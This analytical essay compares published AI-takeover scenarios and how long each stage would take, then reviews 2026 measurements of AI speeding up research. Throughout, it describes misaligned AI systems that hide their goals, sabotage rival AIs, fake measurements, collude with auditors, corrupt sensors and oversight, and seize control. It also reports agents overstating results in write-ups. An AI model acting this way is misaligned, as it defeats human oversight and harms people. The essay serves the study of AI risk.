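Months are counted from December 2025, and 2031 is taken to mean the start of that year. Stages three and four happen at the same time, so together they add only about four months. At the start of this period, U3 thinks roughly a hundred times faster than human experts, but many of its physical experiments take days, and Clymer calls these delays its biggest bottleneck. U3 tries to use each day well by running many tests in simulation.

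U3 also tricks the United States and China into a war shortly before it attacks. The war takes months to arrange and fills a good part of the story, but it is not a stage of the takeover, because U3 expects to beat the world's armed forces without it and only wants better odds.

The story's dates for the war are inconsistent. The war begins in July 2026 and the attack comes two weeks later, but Clymer dates the attack to June. July seems more likely to be the intended month, because Clymer describes March as four months earlier, though the difference is only a few weeks. Clymer says that the story is not a prediction and that he does not expect AI to progress so fast. Most of the story's dates have now passed without anything of the kind happening, so the useful parts are the order of events and the gaps between them.

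The "two years" in Clymer's title run from February 2025, when OpenEye has only an earlier, much weaker system, to January 2027. As measured here, the takeover takes about thirteen months to defeat humanity and at least five years to reach self-sufficiency.

The point of no return is harder to place. Clymer writes that humanity has already lost in early 2026, when the war has hardly begun. That is about three months after the start, much as in *AI 2027*. But U3 then has no armies and almost no robots. It controls OpenEye's data centres and a modest amount of computing elsewhere. AI systems at other companies are warning people about it, and one accuses it outright. Officials ignore the warnings because OpenEye's competitors would obviously benefit from a delay. U3 estimates that OpenEye would need nearly six months to clean up its machines by hand, and would be reluctant to do so with rivals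 so close behind. As with Agent-5 in December 2027, people could still act, but Clymer does not expect them to.

### Factories before or after the attack

The two stories have the same number of stages and nearly the same first interval. Their later dates are far apart.

| Measured from the first hidden act to | *AI 2027* | Clymer's story |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return, as the authors see it | About 3 months | About 3 months |
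| Open seizure | About 33 months | About 7 months |
| Defeat of humanity | About 33 months | About 13 months |
| Self-sufficiency | Undated, perhaps 27 months | 5 years or more |

Consensus-1 builds its industry first and attacks once it no longer needs people, whereas U3 attacks when its industry consists of hidden bases and human recruits. In August 2026, shortly after the attack in Clymer's story, there would have been a million humans for every robot if nobody had died. U3 makes up for its shortage of robots by offering people what they need to survive in return for their labour.

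An AI that attacks first wins sooner, but its industrial stage is much slower. In *AI 2027* that stage takes about two years. Investors put in trillions of dollars, workers who have lost their jobs come to the zones for very high pay, and the ordinary economy supplies whatever the robots can't yet make. U3 has destroyed most of this support, so it needs about four years, even though Clymer describes the recovery as quick.

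One reader reasonably objected in a comment on Clymer's story that 3% of humanity could not maintain all the industry that an AI depends on, so U3 would soon stop working. The survivors would number about 240 million, but they are scattered and starving, and few of them will know how to repair a chip factory or a power grid. Before attacking, U3 fills its bases with AI hardware, batteries and construction machinery, and protects chosen helpers. The most doubtful part of the plan is whether those stocks would last until U3 could make replacements, which Clymer covers in a few sentences. If they would not, U3 would have to build much more before attacking, and its plan would start to look like Consensus-1's.

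In the AXRP interview, Lifland suggested that an escaped AI might try Clymer's route, offering help to countries that agree to cooperate, but said it seemed harder than taking over from inside. Clymer's details partly support that view. U3 limits its outside computing to the equivalent of about 10,000 high-end AI chips to avoid attention. It has not really left the company it betrayed, because it still does much of its heavier thinking in that company's data centres.

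U3 chooses the riskier order because other AI systems are becoming more numerous and more capable every day, and some of them know what it is. U3 sabotages the ones it can reach, but others are too well defended. It therefore can't wait, as Agent-5 does, for heads of state to put it in charge of their armies or for chief executives to build the economy around it. Agent-5 has only one serious rival, which is weaker, has no loyalty to humans and is willing to make a deal.

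If neither AI had that kind of rival, both could wait. The long covert plan looks less secure when several companies are evenly matched. Filan suggested to Lifland that, with three leading companies, a misaligned AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thought officials would probably come to trust one system more than the rest, and that several misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, but was not sure of either. More companies would also mean more AIs that could watch for a rogue one, which would make escape harder too. Competition among several companies would therefore not necessarily push a real system towards U3's plan, and might leave it with no good plan.

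### What the authors have revised

*AI 2027* puts the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027 because its writers thought that was the most likely single year, though they were never confident in it. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the writers' research group, AI Futures Project, reports that it later slipped further. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035.

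Since then the forecasts have moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress down. Agent-4 has about this level of ability when the takeover starts in the scenario, so the forecasts again put that start at roughly the same date as the scenario does.

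A change in the speed of AI progress could alter the three-month and 33-month durations, but moving the whole scenario earlier or later would not. From the start, *AI 2027* treated progress up to five times slower or faster than it described for 2027 as plausible. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

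In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised their model of AI progress and graded the scenario again. They found that progress had sped up to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The revised model gave a lower chance of a very fast climb, because it now included the time needed to train systems with newly discovered methods. In an interview AXRP published that month, Lifland gave a median of two years for the climb and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. In the scenario, the climb takes nine months, from March to December 2027, but starts from a slightly higher level of coding ability.

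A crude way to apply these figures is to lengthen the first interval by the same factor as the climb and leave the other thirty months unchanged.

| Speed of AI progress | To the point of no return | To open seizure |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 3 months | 33 months |
| 75% of the scenario's pace | 4 months | 34 months |
| 65% of the scenario's pace | 4.6 months | About 35 months |
| Two-year climb (Lifland's median) | 8 months | 38 months |
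| Ten-year climb | 40 months | 70 months |

The speed of AI improvement has quite a large effect on the length of the first interval but little effect on the total, unless improvement is very slow. The calculation is crude because people spend some of the first three months making decisions, which would not take longer just because AI improved more slowly. Slower improvement would also give people more time to notice what was happening and hold a second vote.

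None of these revisions concerns the time needed to build factories, which accounts for most of the 33 months. Slower AI progress might even shorten that stage. If AI took ten years to go from automated coding to superintelligence, companies would spend those years building robots for ordinary commercial reasons, and much of the industry a misaligned system needed could already exist when it gained control.

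## AI-run institutions and gradual loss of control

People might hand over authority to AI for the same commercial reasons that lead them to build robots. A misaligned system would then have little more power to seize, because AI would already be running factories, banks, regulators and armies. In most scenarios of this kind, the loss of control takes years or decades, and in several of them no AI ever plans a takeover.

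### Christiano's story, stage by stage

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) starts with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, choose investments, and help the US military decide which drones to buy. People still understand roughly what is going on, and they are making a lot of money. American officials worry mainly that falling even a few years behind China would make the US irrelevant.

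Next, people lose the ability to judge the work itself. They can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or follow an investment argument that depends on strange claims about the economy six months from now, so they judge by results, such as whether the account balance rises or the cities survive the war games. Some systems learn to fake the results. A financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it to make it seem safe.

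These problems are easy to fix at first. People penalise any fraud they discover later, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. The systems learn that an early measurement is only a clue to their real target, which also requires that nothing look suspicious the following year.

People then automate the oversight too. Drones become capable of theft, kidnapping and extortion that nobody can trace to a person, so people respond with surveillance and bookkeeping systems that machines build, run and keep upgrading. As far as anyone can tell, these systems work. Military commanders stop understanding their own army, because automated systems order its weapons from fully automated contractors. People learn to ignore warnings from AI watchdogs, because a system trained to find frightening stories always finds some.

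In the last stage, machines tamper with or destroy the sensors, seize data centres, and replace the training data with endless good news, so no report ever shows a problem. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

By the counting rule, this story has five stages: automated industry and finance, scoring by results, automated oversight, automated armies, and the failure of the sensors. Oversight and armies develop side by side, so only the slower of the two adds to the total time. Self-sufficiency probably comes before the other endpoints, since the automated factories are mostly supplying other automated factories while people could still shut everything down. People don't do so because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and at some later, undated point they lose the ability. Open seizure comes last and is barely visible, because the reports stay good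 throughout. In Clymer's story, by contrast, self-sufficiency comes years after the attack.

Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, when technology changes too fast for people to follow, would take 3 to 30 years. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about where to draw the line for "kind of weird". His story follows roughly the three-year version, which he thought a bit fast. He found slower versions significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. For example, if it takes two years to find and fix a new kind of cheating, people can do that once in three years but fifteen times in thirty.

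At the start, each system only has to plan as far as the next payment or report. But once a system loses its reward for fraud discovered a year later, it has to plan at least a year ahead, so people lengthen its planning horizon whenever they make oversight stricter. In the last stage, many systems need something close to a joint plan, because they have to act together to keep the reports good forever.

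Christiano also sketched two variants in which the machines have less to do at the end. A system whose only goal was to maximize its own score could seize just the hardware it runs on. A system with an unrelated goal might plan from the beginning, behaving well in training to gain power later. It would then only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled. Christiano expected failure to come somewhat earlier in both variants.

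### Systems that stay useful until a crisis

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had discussed both kinds of motive two years before. In its first part, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, and the measurements slowly stop matching what people wanted, although no AI system is seeking power. Police forces reduce the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing the complaints. Investors own ever more valuable shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has some effect on the world. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

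In the second part, some systems do seek influence. Training doesn't remove them, because a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well. Early on, they make themselves useful by earning money for their owners or giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would shock them into a larger response.

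In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Behaving well is then no longer the best way for AI systems to keep their influence. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that would probably be the first moment at which recovery was impossible. A few systems fail and worsen the crisis, which causes more systems to fail. It could also happen quietly. For example, a general gives an order, nothing happens, and the emergency response turns out to rely on the same machines.

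None of these systems needs to know the date in advance or agree on one with the others. Each has to notice whether behaving well still serves its aims, and it could check that every day for thirty years. It must also care about the influence it would have after its current task, but that open-ended aim doesn't require a thirty-year plan.

The final loss of control can be much shorter than the build-up to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it briefly wiped almost a trillion dollars off US shares. The fall and rebound together took less than half an hour, but the move to automated trading had taken years. The duration of a takeover of this kind would likewise be minutes or years, depending on the starting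 point chosen. The outcome would differ, though, because the market recovered.

### Companies that never rebel

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios without an AI rebellion. In the main one, software firms sell "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and together they can operate without supplies from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.

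Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages. The rest of the story has no dates. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to everyone's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

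The scenario has about four stages: automated management, a self-contained web of companies, governments that can no longer keep up, and the depletion of resources people need to survive. The point of no return comes at the end of the third stage. The scenario gives a rough duration only for the second.

Critch retold the story with different parts automated first. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, regulators demand detailed reports, and countries with looser rules attract the companies until the strict countries relax theirs or fall behind. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. Similarly, when a group walks to a restaurant, different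 people lead at different times, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

The flash economy is the fast version. A fictional company releases free bargaining software on day 1. By day 60 dozens of automated organisations are using it, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The automated organisations start building mines and factories within six months, and factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year. Events happen in much the same order as in the slow version, because competition drives both. The speed depends on how quickly organisations can copy what works.

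In the production web, people can lose control without any company foreseeing it. The management software searches for ways to increase profits, and a company that builds a mine plans several years ahead, as mining companies already do.

Two reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed about how much this matters. One called it among the most important posts on the subject because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require an agent that sets out to take over. The other thought the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post distracts from them. The first reviewer, though, doubted that companies would always adopt the most efficient option, since big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. If so, the "few years" could be considerably longer.

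The disagreement about agency is hardest to settle when people try to shut the companies down. Competition explains why a company builds a factory, but somebody or something also has to defend it. In the version with adapting banks, some of the defenders are human. Governments find that they could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

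### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions also serve people because they have always needed them to function, and that this less visible reason may matter more. The paper considers what would happen to the economy, culture and the state if they no longer needed people.

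Wages have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People's role in the economy can also start to decline before AI can do their jobs, because they stop learning skills they expect machines to take over.

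Ideologies have needed human followers, so one that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. This has limited the harm culture can do. If AI systems can create, spread and act on ideas, a destructive ideology could persist after those communities are gone.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes already tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by the profits of AI companies. It would also have less to fear from a revolt if machines did most of the policing.

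Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because fixing a problem in one often shifts the burden to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

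The paper does not give an overall duration. In its historical examples, governments seized property and revoked rights within a few years, while investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to giving a date when they quote a 2024 forecast by Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch placed most of that probability on control being lost between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. Under this forecast, extinction could follow the loss of control almost immediately or up to twenty years later, and the time taken to cede control is not specified.

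*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a duration based on a simulation. AI-run media draw attention to visible crises, so governments move their experts from prevention to emergencies and lose the ability to plan for themselves. As this ability declines, they delegate more to AI, whose built-in values stay fixed while people's values change. After 15 to 20 years in the simulation, human capacity is too low to recover. This takes 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for important problems.

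The process might begin earlier than these accounts suggest. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, humans would already be losing influence while they still hold all the jobs. That would make the "first large transfer of decisions", which marks the start of a passive scenario, even harder to date.

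### Accumulating damage

A gradual process can also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to absorb shocks until some event causes a collapse from which it never recovers. The paper's thought experiment is set in 2040. Companies have been deploying AI rapidly since the late 2020s, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Manipulation has made reasonable public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and surveillance has spread to democracies.

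Kasirzadeh uses the year only as a setting and describes the time axis of the accompanying graph as purely illustrative. The length of such a process would depend heavily on luck. If society had become so fragile that a large enough shock would cause its collapse, and such a shock had a 5% chance of occurring each year, the average wait would be twenty years, but the collapse could also come within a month.

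Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe harm that builds up slowly. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, but in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit et al. describe, they keep working, perhaps better than ever, and no longer depend on people.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI ends badly, it will most likely be because of a "hot mess" with no single cause. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI and data-centre construction slows, which makes computing scarce. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the US government stops the general release of new models, so the best ones are used only for national security and for AI research inside AI companies. China then starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead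 and is tempted to strike first. Each step is an understandable response to the one before. Barak compares this to the First World War, which no country involved had meant to last four years.

### Decades without a long-range planner

The accounts differ in who has to plan, and only some of their AI systems need to plan far ahead. The planning horizons below are inferred from the stories, where they are seldom stated.

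| Account | Who has to plan | How far ahead | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2021 story | Each system, and many together at the end | To the next report at first, indefinitely at the end | Good measurements |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Each influence-seeking system | Beyond its current task, with no fixed date | Influence |
| Production web | Each company | The life of an investment | Output |
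| Gradual disempowerment | Each company, government and user | The next quarter, budget or election | Profit, security, convenience |
| Accumulative risk | Many unconnected people and systems | The task at hand | Many different things |

Short planning horizons can add up to a long process. In an invented example, a finance ministry with 1,000 analysts buys an AI forecasting service on a one-year contract, which it keeps renewing. The system aims only to forecast well in the current year. Each year 8% of the remaining analysts leave, and because the forecasts are excellent, no minister sees a reason to replace them. After twenty years about 190 analysts are left, and few of them have ever made a forecast without the system. The ministry can no longer manage on its own, although neither the ministers nor the AI planned beyond the next contract renewal.

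The AI doesn't have to remember anything from one year to the next, because each year's changes persist in the ministry's empty posts and lost skills. The elapsed time is the sum of all the steps, here twenty years, but the AI only has to plan as far ahead as the longest step, which is one year. A system that *intended* to make the ministry dependent on it over the same period would have to plan twenty years ahead.

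The forecasting system's developers could test it for hidden long-term goals and correctly find none. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that whole societies could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked.

A process without a planner has no one to adapt it when it meets resistance. A scheming AI could change its approach, whereas the forecasting contract would lapse if a new minister disliked it. For the drift to last decades, there has to be a steady pressure in one direction, and these accounts mostly rely on competition to provide it.

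### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in the gradual scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them. He focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit's group, and argues that in both accounts every feedback loop makes matters worse and none slows the process down.

People would probably fight back, as they have before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and global as it is in the scenarios, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies.

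People might react before vastly more capable AI arrives. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by the expectation of such AI. It could redirect AI development or prevent the expected breakthrough.

There seems to be no published reply yet, but the original papers answer some of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries which limit AI would fall behind those that don't, and that automated police could stop protests early. They don't treat the slide as inevitable, since they propose remedies and believe that people can still intervene. Kasirzadeh's graph includes partial recoveries. The machine-breaking riots support either side, since they show both that people resist and that resistance can fail. Jedlička concedes that the riots' direct effects were often short-lived. The point about differences between countries is harder to answer. If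 some countries kept control, their people could reverse the loss elsewhere, unless competition weakened them too.

A simple model shows how much resistance could change the length of the process. Let *C* be people's capacity to run their institutions without AI. It starts at 100, and below 40 it can never recover. People lose a fraction *r* of it each year and rebuild an amount *g*:

d*C*/d*t* = *g* − *rC*

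If *r* is 5% a year, the time to the point of no return depends on *g* as follows.

| Capacity rebuilt each year | Years until capacity falls to 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 1.9 | 69 |
| 2.5 | Never |

The inputs are invented, though the first two results fall within the ranges Sahoo gives for a world without safeguards and a world with them. Capacity settles at *g*/*r*, so rebuilding 2 or more a year keeps it from falling below the threshold. When rebuilding is just under 2 a year, a small increase adds decades to the time before capacity falls that far. Sahoo concludes that standard safeguards delay disempowerment without preventing it, but in this model that holds only for weak safeguards. Sahoo's mechanisms reinforce one another, which would make *r* rise as *C* falls. People would then have to rebuild more, or start sooner. Nobody has measured *r* or *g* for a real government.

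Resistance could also shorten the process. A government that feared an uprising might automate its police and army sooner, and Jedlička notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He also thinks a gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before a revolution interrupted it. The durations in these accounts are best read as how long the process would take without interruption.

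### Takeovers that nobody planned

Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" for AI risks in general because a threat model normally specifies who acts, and some AI risks have no clear threat actor. A takeover requires only that AI systems end up with control that humans cannot take back, whether or not anyone intended it.

By that test, Christiano's 2021 story and the second part of *What failure looks like* are both takeovers. The production web and gradual disempowerment count only if AI systems actually make the decisions at the end. If a few owners or officials could still overrule them, most people would have lost their influence to those people rather than to AI. Kasirzadeh's collapse and Barak's war could be just as disastrous, but they don't put AI in charge.

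*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes distinctions from the philosopher Adam Bales that help with the unclear cases. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by leaving them less able to get what they want, or disenfranchise people by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to an unplanned takeover, and people could still live comfortably under it.

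The second half of the test, that humans cannot take control back, is harder to apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A society content with its machines may never try to regain influence, so it may never find out whether it could. The point of no return in a gradual takeover might therefore be impossible to date, even afterwards.

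Years of unplanned delegation to AI could also make a later, deliberate takeover much faster. In the invented case of the misaligned system and its loyal successor, gaining authority and building industry take fifty months. If a system with the same aims appeared after fifteen years of gradual delegation, the ministries might already depend on it and the factories might already exist, so its plan could take only months.

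## Time to gain capability and authority

Delegation could shorten a misaligned AI system's takeover by years, because people do most of the work in two of the stages it needs. Developers make AI systems more capable, and companies and governments decide what those systems may control. These people act for their own reasons, so the AI may have to do little more than be good at its job. The two stages can move at very different speeds. A company can retrain a model in weeks, while a legislature may take a year to agree on a budget.

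### How AI research could speed itself up

AI improves when developers use more computing power and when they find better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. An AI that does research mainly speeds up the search for algorithms. *AI 2027* expresses this as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 by January 2027. Algorithms account for only about half of all AI progress, so a multiplier of 3 makes AI as a whole improve twice as fast:

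½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

A multiplier on research speed brings discoveries sooner but does not increase the number left to find. *AI 2027* gives an example in which the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year until the multiplier jumps to 100, after which the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten more halvings, AI researchers would run out after 18 to 37 days. Reaching superintelligence therefore requires many undiscovered improvements as well as fast researchers.

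Computing power limits the pace of AI research because researchers have to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better algorithm works. Ideas that work on small models can fail on large ones, so some tests use a large share of a company's chips. The AI researchers also need chips to run on. A company that replaced a thousand people with a million AI researchers could think much harder about each experiment and waste fewer runs, but it couldn't run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

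Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress by having researchers work faster would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If that gain was fourfold, its staff would have to work about forty times as fast. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed that working five times as fast would be enough, and understood AI Futures Project's model to imply about eight times.

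In a simple model, if researchers work *L* times as fast while the supply of chips grows as before, progress runs at *L*ᵃ times its usual speed. The lower *a* is, the more the shortage of chips holds researchers back.

| Speed-up of researchers that doubles progress | *a* | Speed of progress with researchers 100 times as fast | Time to make five years' ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 7.3 times | 8 months |
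| 8 times (AI Futures Project's model) | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 13 months |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 2.4 times | 25 months |

The same researchers need eight months in one row and two years in another. The formula also extrapolates from guesses about a doubling to well beyond anything observed. In addition, *a* would probably fall as chips became scarcer relative to researchers.

### Forecasts of the climb

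In *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. The scenario allows for this to happen up to five times faster or slower, which gives a range of just under two months to almost four years. Agent-4 starts hiding its goals about six months in. OpenBrain's staff direct the work until then, so those six months don't count toward the length of the takeover.

The April 2026 forecasts that AI Futures Project published for Kokotajlo and Lifland also give an idea of how long this stage might take. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. Coding counts as fully automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median was roughly mid-2029 and Lifland's was roughly mid-2033,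 both about a year and a half earlier than their January medians.

Kokotajlo's medians for the two milestones are about one year apart and Lifland's are about three years apart, although subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate of the interval. Lifland's later median for the full rise in capability was two years.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long been sceptical of fast takeoffs, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He has argued for years that research effort and computing power complement each other, so a huge increase in one achieves little without more of the other. If he is right, gains in capability will have to wait for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence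 explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so he disagrees with Kokotajlo mostly about how likely a very fast takeoff is.

### What the 2026 measurements show

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

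If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to take over 80% of the work to make the project five times as fast. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results that the company published in November:

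| Research task | Earlier in 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone. If they had started delegating harder tasks, the agents would have improved more than the figures show.

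Some tasks are much harder to automate than others, which affects how long AI would take to gain capability. OpenAI said in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. By then its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day, but high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

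Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could do one of the hard tasks, inventing a new method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Agents also overstated their results in write-ups. The test covered only one invention, but it suggests that AI was then much better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas.

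Unlike the figures above, METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled measures how fast AI is improving, at least for well-defined tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying benchmark result as 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

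METR's estimate can be compared with the multiplier in *AI 2027*. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of all progress, that requires a multiplier of 2.6 on algorithmic progress, which the scenario reaches around the end of 2026. METR made its estimate in October, so this would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario, though by less than the five months that Lifland and colleagues calculated. But METR's estimate of the pace falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. The same calculation then gives a multiplier of 1.6, about the scenario's level in early 2026.

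Outsiders can't easily settle which figure is better. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

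OpenAI's researchers reported less help from AI. In a survey that EconoTimes also covers, they were asked a hypothetical question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. Even in the top row of the table of speed-ups, that would make progress only about 25% faster. Either AI helps Anthropic much more than it helps OpenAI, or researchers underestimate how much it helps, or it speeds up progress in ways other than adding the equivalent of more staff, such as making better use of chips.

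Together, the measurements make it unlikely that AI would take many decades to gain capability, at least in work that computers can check. Both nine months and several years are consistent with the measurements, because nobody knows how quickly AI will get better at choosing what to work on.

### Whether an AI can shorten the climb

A misaligned system can shorten this stage by doing the good research its developers want from it. A system that cared only about finishing today's experiment would shorten the stage just as much as one planning a takeover over the next decade.

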